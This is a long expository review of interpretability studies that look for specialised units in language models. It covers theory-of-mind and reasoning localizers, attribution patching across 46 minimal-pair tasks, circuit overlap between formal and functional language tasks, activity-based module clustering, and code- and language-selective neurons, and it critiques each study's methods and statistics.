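GameBeliefs is also the localizer with the best-matched control, since the two conditions share every word of the story. The pooled localizer drew on all 1,400 items, and its units passed at least nine of the ten tests on new items, but disabling them did no more damage to ToM than disabling the control units. The MoralIntent units were also reliably selective, but disabling them did no more damage than disabling the controls either. A good match between the conditions seems to matter more than the number of stories, but this is a guess based on only four sets of material.

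### Whether these are units for reasoning about minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for ToM and pragmatics. The two abilities overlap somewhat in people, since recognising that a remark is ironic involves working out what the speaker thinks. The researchers call the use of shared mechanisms functional integration, and the use of separate ones functional specialisation.

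The ablations support the idea that ToM and pragmatics share units. Every localizer that found units that mattered for ToM also found units that mattered for pragmatics, and to a similar degree. Ordinary test scores also support this. Across 48 models, those that did better on ToM also did better on pragmatics (r = 0.68). After controlling for size and tuning, a model's ToM score predicted its pragmatics score better than its language score did. This comparison helps account for the tendency of good models to do well on everything, but only in part, because language tests don't fully measure general ability.

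Another experiment on 13 of the models makes a social explanation less certain. The researchers gave them an entity-tracking test, which involves no people or beliefs. The model reads a list of what is in each of several boxes, then completes a statement about one of them. For most localizers, including GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, disabling the ToM units hurt entity tracking more than it hurt ToM or pragmatics. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent.

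So these units may track which thing goes with which. False-belief stories require a lot of this tracking, since a model has to follow an object that moves while a character is away. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that ToM and pragmatics may share tracking mechanisms as well as social ones. But their ablations can't show that a social component remains once tracking is accounted for.

The language tests also don't establish that the units are specialised for ToM. Averaged over localizers, the ablations did not credibly lower language scores, but they also did not credibly damage pragmatics more than language. Only the GameBeliefs ablation credibly lowered language scores, and it also had by far the largest effect on ToM. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their support for functional integration as "suggestive".

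### Family, size and tuning

The 20 models come from four families (Llama, Falcon-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5) and form ten pairs, each with a base model and a tuned one, so they are a better sample for comparing models than the earlier set. Tuned models scored higher than base models on ordinary tests, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones.

Model size made no credible difference to the effect of the ablations across small (up to 8 billion parameters), medium (up to 32 billion) and large (up to 72 billion) models. The selected units also sat in similar layers in models of all sizes. These results count against the idea that the first experiment missed ToM units in some models because those models were too small, but the intervals are too wide to exclude it. For ToM, the interval for the difference between large and medium models runs from −0.12 to 0.42, and its upper end is larger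 than the average effect of disabling ToM units.

There is even less evidence about tuning and family. Tsvilodub and colleagues plot the results for each model and note that their predictions hold overall but not in every subset of the results. In their regression for the ablations, tuning has the same effect on accuracy in every condition, and family isn't included. The regression therefore can't show whether tuned models depend on ToM units more than base models do, or whether Falcon models differ from Llama models. The ten pairs could be used to answer the question about tuning, which would help show whether training method explains the differences between models, but the paper doesn't report this test.

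### How much of the difference could be noise

Even the scores of intact models can vary between experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 97.8% of ToMi's false-belief questions right in the experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same type of question from the same source, with the same instruction, but they don't list ToMi among the tests on which this model scored above chance. They don't list it for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat either, which had scored 63.6%. Small differences in formatting or in how the researchers scored the answers seem the most likely cause. If such details can change scores this much, they could also create or remove a ten-point gap after an ablation.

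The number of models with apparent units in the first experiment is close to what chance would produce. Suppose a model counts as specialised if disabling the chosen units does more damage than disabling any of the three random sets. With no specialisation anywhere, an average of 2.5 models in ten would qualify, and four or more would qualify in about 22% of experiments. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted three models for reasoning and four for ToM, though they didn't use this rule. Phi's eight-point loss on MATH stands out from the rest, but noise could account for the presence or absence of an effect in most of the other models.

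The repetitions don't show that the models are alike. Nobody has published results specifically for Phi's MD units with more random draws, or retested Gemma-1.1-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Nobody has done for reasoning what Tsvilodub and colleagues did for ToM either, so the reasoning results are still based on addition and subtraction. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the MD localizer.

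All three experiments also looked only at the outputs of whole blocks and disabled units by setting them to zero. This is a drastic change for a unit whose activity is normally far from zero, so some of the damage may have little to do with what the unit encodes. A model could also have specialised components inside its blocks that are not clearly detectable in any single output position. Jamaa and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend examining the hidden activity within each block.

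## Tracing which neurons change the answer in larger models

Han and colleagues examined the feed-forward neurons inside the blocks of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by how much each contributes to the model's choice of answer rather than by how active it is. In all six models, they found neurons that matter mostly for one of four kinds of task: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Either these larger models differ from the ones in the first localizer experiment, or the localizers miss components that most models have.

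### Forty-six tasks made of minimal pairs

The researchers assembled 46 tasks:

- Eight language tasks, mostly about grammatical form, such as choosing "stand" over "stands" after "the actresses".
- Twenty formal reasoning tasks, of which nine are arithmetic, four are logic and seven are computer code or simple algorithms.
- Nine physical reasoning tasks, such as whether an object will float, dissolve or break.
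- Nine social reasoning tasks, of which three concern emotions, two beliefs and goals, two relationships and two moral or social norms.

Each task has between 204 and 2,664 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two versions of a problem, an original and an alternative, that differ in a detail that changes the correct answer. In one arithmetic pair, "86 + 15" becomes "86 + 16". In one social pair, Ali has just won a competition in one version and just lost it in the other, and the task is to answer how Ali feels.

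None of the social tasks is a false-belief test like those in the localizer experiments. In the closest one, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to predict whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali is right in both versions, so the model never has to distinguish Ali's belief from the facts.

The six models, all instruction-tuned, were Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large-123B. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it answered both versions correctly. They dropped a task for any model that did this on fewer than 60% of the pairs (guessing would give 25%). This left all 46 tasks for Qwen2.5-72B and 35 for OLMo-2.

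### How attribution patching scores a neuron

Ablating neurons one at a time would be slow. Mistral-Small has 40 blocks with 32,768 neurons each, or 1,310,720 in total, so it would take more than a million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once. It needs one run on each version of the problem and one backward pass, which is the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula is:

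attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the original answer would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the two answers' logits, which are the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

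Han and colleagues illustrate the formula with subject-verb agreement. The original, "The keys on the table", should continue with "are", and the alternative, "The key on the table", with "is". The numbers below are invented, to show how three neurons might score:

| Neuron | Activity, "keys" | Activity, "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
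| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron B distinguishes plural from singular more sharply than neuron A does, so it would rank first in a localizer that contrasted plural and singular sentences. But the choice of verb doesn't depend on B, so its attribution is zero. Neuron C influences the verb but has the same activity in both versions, so it can't be how the model determines which verb is right. Only A's activity both differs between the versions and influences the verb.

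The researchers summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the highest-scoring 0.1%. They considered only neurons with positive scores, whose activity favours the correct answer. This gave 1,311 neurons per task in Mistral-Small and 2,523 in Mistral-Large.

Attribution patching has two weaknesses here. It assumes that a neuron's effect grows in proportion to its activity, which is only roughly true, so the researchers also checked the results with ablations. They measured attribution only at the last token before the answer, so the scores leave out earlier activity, such as a neuron detecting the plural at "keys". The method therefore favours neurons close to the final decision and could miss some that do most of the reasoning earlier in the text.

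### How much the tasks share

Han and colleagues compared the sets of neurons for each pair of tasks using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Across the six models, the index averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. The same-domain index was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high, depending on the model, and the difference was significant in every model. When the researchers shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one.

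A Jaccard index is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into neurons. If two tasks each select 1,311 neurons and have an index of J, the number they share is

shared neurons = 2 × 1,311 × J / (1 + J)

In a model the size of Mistral-Small, 12.9% therefore means about 300 shared neurons, and 3.0% means about 76. Two random sets of 1,311 neurons out of 1,310,720 would share about one. (Mistral-Small's own figures are 11.1% and 3.2%, or about 262 and 81 neurons.)

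The separation is a matter of degree. Tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance, perhaps because some neurons help select an answer whatever the question is about. Two tasks in the same domain typically share only about 23% of their selected neurons. That is less overlap than in brain imaging studies, where very different language tasks engage much the same language network. The cut-off could account for some of the low overlap, because a neuron that just misses the top 0.1% in one of the two tasks doesn't count as shared.

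The researchers also tested whether a clustering algorithm would recover the four domains without being told which task belonged where. It divided the tasks into four groups based on their overlap. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the domains was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means agreement only by chance. The algorithm therefore put most tasks where the brain evidence suggests they belong, but the result doesn't show that there are four domains, because the researchers set that number.

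The six models also have very similar overlap patterns, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. This means that if we compare two pairs of tasks in any two models, the same pair overlaps more in both models about 85% of the time on average, ignoring ties. The models come from four families whose developers trained them separately, so this is quite strong evidence that large models tend to divide these particular tasks in similar ways.

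Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers.

### What happens when other values replace the neurons' own

To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and changed their values while the model worked on another. For example, to test neurons selected with a logic task on addition, they would give the model "86 + 15" but set those neurons to the values they take for "86 + 16". If the neurons carry information the model needs for addition, its answer should move towards the answer to "86 + 16". The researchers did this for all 2,070 combinations of a selection task and a different test task.

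Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. The table shows the results for each domain in percentages or percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same-domain tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss caused by other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
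| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning has the most weight in the headline averages because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average same-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 26. That is still far above the loss across domains, so the conclusion holds.

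The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. The neurons identified for different social tasks overlap significantly more with each other than with those for other domains (p = 0.017), but the ablation effects are not significant. Disturbing social neurons harmed other social tasks more than tasks in other domains (p = 0.074), and it harmed social tasks more than disturbing other neurons did (p = 0.146). With only nine social tasks, the effect could be real but modest. Still, nobody has clearly shown separate social components by ablation in these models either.

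The language neurons seem the most clearly separate from those for other domains, but they were selected for a narrower ability than the localizer's language units. Mistral-7B produced gibberish without its language units, whereas disturbing the language neurons in these larger models lowered scores in other domains by half a point at most. Most of the language tasks test grammatical form, so the selected neurons probably help the model choose the form of a word rather than understand the whole problem. They can be separate from reasoning neurons even if the model uses many of the same components to read a problem and solve it.

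One example of free writing fits this interpretation. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical errors but got the physics right when its language neurons were set to zero. When the researchers instead zeroed its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions. They tested only this one question, and they disabled 5% of the neurons, 50 times as many as in the main experiment, to make the effect visible.

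### Shared templates, answers and cut-offs

Tasks in the same domain often look alike, so they might share neurons because of their format or wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two scenarios with answers and then a third without one, so 21 of the 36 possible pairs of physical tasks share this template. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are versions of one design that vary in how many numbers they use (two or three), how the numbers are written (digits or words), and which operations they require (addition and subtraction, or multiplication and division).

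Han and colleagues tested part of this explanation by measuring how similar the tasks' prompts are. They compared word counts, vectors for individual words, sentence embeddings (lists of numbers representing a whole sentence's meaning) and the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before its first block. They then used the algorithm to cluster the tasks by each kind of similarity. They also used regressions to check whether being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap between tasks with equally similar prompts.

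| Measure | Agreement of clusters with domains | Effect of shared domain on overlap, after controlling for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Neuron overlap recovers the domains much better than any of the four similarity measures, and the domain effect remains significant after every control (p < 0.001). But controlling for sentence embeddings, the richest of the four measures, leaves an effect only about a third as large as the other controls do. Similar content or format may therefore account for much of the apparent specialisation. However, questions about feelings have similar meanings because they call for social reasoning, so controlling for meaning could also remove some real specialisation.

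The social and physical tasks offer another way to separate format from domain, because three social tasks and seven physical tasks use the same kind of template, with two answered scenarios before the question. If format drives the overlap, these three social tasks should share unusually many neurons with the seven physical ones. The physical domain has the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7%, which fits this idea but has other possible explanations. The researchers' regressions don't single out these pairs.

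The controls also compare only prompts, not answers. Attribution is measured at the last token before the answer, so some selected neurons may just promote a type of answer. All nine arithmetic tasks end in numbers, and a neuron that helps produce numbers could matter for all of them without doing any arithmetic. Similarly, six of the nine social tasks switch between something good and something bad, such as joy and sadness, moral and immoral, or helping and coercing. Neurons that track whether a situation is pleasant could matter for all six without being involved in reasoning about minds.

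The strength of the separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers select. They repeated the overlap analysis in all six models with different cut-offs, and the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B only:

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Accuracy loss within domains | Accuracy loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
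| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The researchers point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains little of this change. Two random sets, each with 5% of the neurons, would have a Jaccard index of only 2.6%, compared with 10.2% for real tasks in different domains. More likely, the few most important neurons are fairly specific to a domain, while many less important ones serve several. Anyone claiming that a model is modular should therefore state what share of its neurons the claim covers.

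### Formal and functional language tasks in smaller models

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle used a related method on models closer in size to those in the first localizer experiment. They started from Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence (grammar and word forms) and functional competence (using language to do things, such as reason or recall facts). Mahowald and colleagues argue that, to use language successfully in real life, models will need a separate module for each. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle asked whether training had already produced this separation.

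They studied five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Five tasks were formal, such as subject-verb agreement, and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box. They left out social reasoning because models of this kind were generally poor at it, so their results are not evidence about theory of mind.

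For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task almost alone. They treated the model as a network in which each attention head (one of several parallel units within a block's attention part) and each feed-forward part sends its output to later ones. They ranked the connections with a refined form of attribution patching, then looked for the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from an alternative version of the problem. This test is stricter than ablation alone because the selected parts must be sufficient for the task as well as necessary. The average circuit for a task contained about 0.7% to 3% of the model's connections.

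The circuits did not form a single language network. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.15 when both tasks were formal, and 0.11 when both were functional or there was one of each. However, every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward components, so the tasks share a great deal at the level of whole components. Any specialisation within the feed-forward components would have to be among their individual neurons, which Han and colleagues later examined.

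The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. A score of 0 meant the circuit did no better than a model in which every connection carries values from the alternative problem, and 1 meant it matched the intact model. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. Clustering tasks by these scores separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones. Overlap counts every shared connection equally, whereas this test depends more on the important ones, so two circuits can partly perform each other's tasks while sharing few connections. Even so, a median of 0.11 means that a formal circuit usually recovers only about a tenth of the intact model's performance on another formal task.

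Han and colleagues found a sharper division for language, with an average overlap of 9.9% between language tasks and 1.0% between language and other tasks. Some of this difference may come from the choice of tasks. Three of their eight language tasks test whether words such as "this" or "these" agree with a noun, so three of the 28 pairs of language tasks are close variants. If those three pairs had an overlap of 50%, they would contribute more than half of the 9.9% average. The two studies also used models that differ in size and training, and one counted connections while the other counted neurons.

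### Grouping neurons by activity alone

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for modules without choosing tasks for them in advance. They gave 8,400 prompts to three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and recorded each neuron's activity on each prompt. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing.

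The algorithm sorts neurons and prompts together into a fixed number of modules. It moves each neuron to the module where it most improves an overall score, then does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The score is high when neurons are very active on the prompts in their own module and when the modules are similar in size. With the number of modules set to 10, 15 or 20, another language model gave the resulting modules labels such as programming, mathematics and writing.

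Yu and colleagues then predicted a new prompt's category from the average activity of each module. With 15 modules, a simple classifier was right about 82% of the time in all three models (81.6%, 81.7% and 82.4%), compared with 14% for guessing. Larger models therefore do not appear more specialised by this measure.

This is evidence that the models' activity differs between kinds of prompt, but weak evidence of modularity. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module and would return the requested number of modules from any network. Yu and colleagues compared the algorithm with other ways of clustering the same activity, but didn't disable any modules to see what the models could no longer do. Some modules also have little to do with mental functions. In one example, the five modules corresponded to instructions to play a role, short queries, text in languages other than English,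 creative writing and programming problems. None of the seven prompt categories tests theory of mind.

### Why this method finds specialisation where localizers did not

Han and colleagues' experiment differed from the first localizer experiment in at least five factors. The table shows which of these factors anyone has varied separately.

| What differs | Localizer experiments | Han and colleagues | Varied separately? |
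|---|---|---|---|
| Size | up to 13 billion parameters at first, later up to 90 billion | 24 to 123 billion | yes, with localizers |
| What they count | positions in the outputs of blocks | neurons inside the feed-forward parts | not for reasoning or social domains |
| How they select | difference in activity | estimated effect on the answer | no |
| How they disable | set to zero | replace with values from the alternative problem | yes, in one model |
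| Which items they use | all items, or all items in tests above chance | only pairs the model solves | no |

Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because neither of the later localizer experiments found clearer effects in larger models. Attribution patching might work better in larger models even though localizers don't, but testing this would require comparing models that differ only in size. Han and colleagues also ran their method on the much smaller GPT-2, but it couldn't do most of the tasks, so the models they compared differed in ability as well as size.

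The evidence on which units to count is indirect. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with whole components and with single positions in each component's output, and both showed a clearer division between formal and functional tasks than connections had. These positions are closer to the localizers' units than to the neurons inside a feed-forward part, so looking at outputs doesn't by itself hide every kind of specialisation. But the study had no social tasks and treated all functional tasks as one group.

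The size of the effect depends heavily on how the neurons are disabled. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared replacement with setting the same neurons to zero. Each cell gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, first on tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Replacement | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
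| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The specialisation still appears with zeroing, but most of the losses are much smaller, because replacement supplies information that points to the wrong answer, while zeroing only removes information. A social effect of 1.5 points would have been indistinguishable from noise in the first localizer experiment, so some models that seemed to lack social units may have had an effect too small for the test to detect.

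Zeroing units can also cause large losses in performance even if those units aren't specialised for the task. Hanna and colleagues note that the values at a few positions in a model's activity can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding them can ruin performance. They suggest that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have located such outliers instead of a language network. That criticism seems too strong as an explanation of how the units were selected, because Welch's t divides by the variation in a unit's activity and so doesn't favour a unit just for having large values. But outliers could explain why disabling random units did so much damage to Phi-3.5-Mini's and Qwen2.5-3B's performance on false-belief questions.

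The change in how researchers select neurons probably matters most, though nobody has tested it on its own. Attribution patching picks neurons that seem to affect answers, so it is less surprising when disturbing them changes answers to similar tasks than when disturbing neurons picked by a localizer does. Using only items the model solves should help too. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat got most false-belief questions wrong even before ablation, so it may not have been tracking beliefs in a way that ablation could disrupt.

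The tests also differ in how far the selected components have to generalise. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units using simple sums and tested them on competition-style mathematics questions, while many of the 46 tasks have close relatives in the same domain. Running attribution patching and a localizer on the same models and tests would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Phi-3.5-Mini, Gemma-1.1-7B and Mistral-7B would be good models to start with, because they showed different patterns in the first experiment. Until then, we can't use the results from larger models to judge whether the smaller ones that seemed to lack specialised units really lack them.

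## What neurons in finished models suggest about the data mix

Few developers publish what their models trained on, so researchers can rarely compare a model's specialised neurons with its data mix. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) instead looked at which kinds of text have their own neurons in three finished models, and inferred from this how training data produces such neurons. They found neurons strongly selective for code or a particular language, but none strongly selective for an academic subject. They also found that the neurons most selective for code matter for mathematics, which could mean that code in the data mix helps create reasoning units.

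### Domain share

The researchers studied three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. They compared two sets of four domains. The first set was academic: quantitative subjects (such as mathematics, physics and formal logic), biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second set was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

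For each neuron, they measured the size of its activity, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and averaged this over all the tokens in a domain's texts. The neuron's domain share is then

share for a domain = average activity in that domain / sum of average activities in all four domains

The invented neurons below show how this works.

| Neuron | English | Code | Spanish | Chinese | Largest share |
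|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Q | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% (code) |
| R | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 80% (Chinese) |

Armstrong and colleagues count a neuron as strongly selective if one domain accounts for more than 60% of its activity. With four domains, such a neuron is more than 4.5 times as active in that domain as in the other three on average. Neuron Q is three times as active for code as for the other domains, so it doesn't qualify.

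### Languages and code pass the threshold, subjects do not

No neuron in any of the three models had more than 60% of its activity on a single academic subject. For at least 99% of neurons, the largest share was 38.8% or less, so they were less than twice as active for their top subject as for the others. Yet a simple probe could identify a question's subject from the models' activity with more than 85% accuracy. The subject information is spread over many neurons that are each slightly more active for one subject.

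For languages and code, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold. The researchers then disabled the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain, by setting their activity to zero, and measured the change in the model's loss. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The table shows the extra increase in loss compared with disabling an equal number of random neurons.

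| Model | Neurons above 60% | Rise in loss, same domain | Rise in loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A rise of 1.82 in loss divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 6, and a rise of 3.37 divides it by about 29. Other domains are almost undamaged. This separation is much cleaner than any found for reasoning or social tasks.

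However, at most one in seven of the disabled neurons had a share above the 60% threshold. The four sets barely overlap, so together they contain about 8% of a model's neurons. Disabling the most selective neurons may still cause most of the damage. In Mistral, disabling the top 0.5% for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09, compared with 8.58 for the top 2%.

The ablation results for subjects are harder to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues call them flat, but they report average accuracy losses of 0.121 to 0.181 for the same subject and 0.031 to 0.076 for other subjects. If these are fractions, disabling a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in that subject and by 3 to 8 in the others. They also say that the loss in the same subject was never more than 2.4 times the loss elsewhere. That can't be right, because the model with a loss of 0.031 in other subjects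 has a ratio of at least 3.9. Part of the gap may come from the elementary science neurons, which hurt performance in every subject when disabled. The paper gives good evidence that no neuron is strongly selective for a subject, but much weaker evidence that disabling a subject's neurons has no specific effect.

### Texts that differ token by token

According to the researchers, separate neurons form only where the training texts differ token by token. Chinese text uses tokens that rarely occur in English, so training on it repeatedly adjusts parameters that are useful for Chinese and leaves most of those for English alone. Biology and physics questions are both written in academic English, so training on either adjusts many of the same parameters.

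If this is right, a model should form separate neurons more easily for arithmetic and code, with their digits and symbols, than for reasoning about other minds, which mostly appears in ordinary prose. That fits the results of Han and colleagues, whose ablations had their largest effects within formal reasoning and their smallest within social reasoning. The explanation would also mean that adding fiction to the data mix might improve a model's social reasoning without giving it any social neurons.

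But the measure is biased towards this explanation. Domain share is an average over tokens, so a neuron that detects Chinese characters will have a very high share for Chinese. A neuron that detects something about the meaning of a whole question may be active on only a few tokens, and so have a low share. We would therefore expect to find selective neurons where the tokens differ between domains, even if other kinds of specialisation were just as common.

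Armstrong and colleagues also report that the sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlap, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.003. This adds little evidence for dedicated language neurons, because a neuron with an unusually high share for one domain must have lower shares for the others. The sets for academic subjects barely overlap either, with an index of at most 0.016, compared with about 0.010 for two random sets of this size. Yet the researchers conclude that subjects have no dedicated neurons.

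### Disabling code neurons hurts mathematics

The result most relevant to reasoning comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in English. The researchers disabled the same sets of neurons and had the models solve 150 of these problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
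| Random 2% | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Qwen scored 17 points lower with its code neurons disabled than with random neurons disabled, Llama 24 points lower and Mistral 16. With 150 problems, a single score has a standard error of about four points, so luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Qwen's gap is less certain than it looks, because its score happened to rise when random neurons were disabled. Disabling its code neurons lowered its score by 12 points compared with the intact model. The researchers drew only one random set per model, so they can't say how much the damage varies between sets.

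Training on code seems to build components that the model also uses for mathematics, since code and arithmetic both require following exact steps and keeping track of values. If so, the share of code in the data mix could help determine whether a model develops reasoning units.

A simpler explanation is that these neurons respond to digits, brackets or equals signs. None of the four domains was mathematical text. The English came from Wikipedia articles and the code from short Python problems, so such a neuron would have a high share for code even if the model had learned it mainly from mathematics. Disabling it would lower GSM8K scores, because the model has to read and write numbers there. Adding mathematical text as a fifth domain or testing the models on logic puzzles without numbers would help separate these explanations, but Armstrong and colleagues did neither.

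The result also doesn't explain why models differ, because all three models showed it. They include Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues found no reasoning units. Disabling its MD units had lowered its MATH score by only about one point more than disabling random units did, whereas disabling its code neurons lowered its GSM8K score by 24 points. The experiments differ in the benchmark, the way the model answers, the number of components disabled and whether those components are units or neurons. Still, a model that seems to have no reasoning units can evidently depend on a small set of neurons for mathematics.

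### Guesses about the training data

Armstrong and colleagues use the Chinese neurons to argue that a set of neurons' function depends on the model's training data. Compared with disabling random neurons, disabling the Chinese neurons lowered GSM8K scores by 10.0 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, and raised them by 0.7 for Mistral. The researchers say this matches how much Chinese mathematics was presumably in each model's pretraining data, but they didn't measure that amount for any of the models.

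The differences are too small to support the argument. Qwen's is two problems out of 150, Mistral's is one, and Llama's is 15, which is about two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. Llama also lost 13 points without its English neurons and eight without randomly chosen ones, so it may just be easier to disrupt than the other two.

Qwen's result doesn't fit the explanation well either. Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops Qwen, so Qwen probably saw at least as much Chinese mathematics in training as Llama did. On the researchers' account, Qwen's Chinese neurons should matter for mathematics at least as much as Llama's do, but they seem to matter very little. Perhaps Qwen handles mathematics with the same neurons in both languages. If so, a small effect could result from either very little or a great deal of Chinese mathematics in the training data.

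The paper's claim that larger models depend more on their language neurons has a similar problem. The average damage rises with size, from 1.82 to 2.19 to 3.37, but each size comes from a different family, with its own data and architecture. Chinese also accounts for most of the average for Mistral, the largest model. Mistral's other three domains average only about 1.6, less than the four-domain average of either smaller model.

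### Why there can be reasoning neurons but no subject neurons

Han and colleagues found reasoning neurons with attribution patching. These neurons can exist even if no neuron is strongly selective for an academic subject, because a neuron's average activity over a topic is not the same as its contribution to an answer.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 0.2 on every token of every question, except that in quantitative questions it jumps to 3 on the one token where the model works out a quantity. If the questions are 50 tokens long, its average for quantitative questions is (49 × 0.2 + 3) / 50 = 0.256, and its average for the other three subjects is 0.2. Its domain share is

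0.256 / (0.256 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 30%

This is only half the threshold, even if the answer depends entirely on the neuron. The jump might also come just after the question, when the model is about to answer. In that case the researchers would have measured a share of exactly 25%, because they recorded only the question. They had a good reason to do so, since in a pilot that included the answer options, the activity mostly reflected which letter the model was going to choose. Han and colleagues, by contrast, looked only at the last token before the answer.

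Ignoring the sign of a neuron's activity hides other neurons. A neuron whose activity is +2 when the answer is "joy" and −2 when it is "sadness" distinguishes the two perfectly, but the size of its activity is the same in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods may find neurons that theirs misses.

The domains don't match either. Questions about law or history mostly test knowledge, and none of the four subjects corresponds to theory of mind, so the absence of subject neurons is not evidence against social units.

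### Tracing abilities to training documents

Some researchers start from an ability and look for the pretraining documents that produced it. They usually estimate a document's influence, which is how much the probability of a given answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. They estimate this from gradients, so they don't have to retrain the model for each document.

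Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the influence of 5 million documents on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For simple mathematics, a document that helped with one question usually helped with others of the same type, although the answers almost never appeared in the most influential documents. The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents. Code was much more common among the most influential documents than in the training data as a whole, which fits the idea that code contributes to mathematical ability. But it was overrepresented both among documents that made correct reasoning more likely and among those that made it less likely, so the study doesn't show that more code would help overall.

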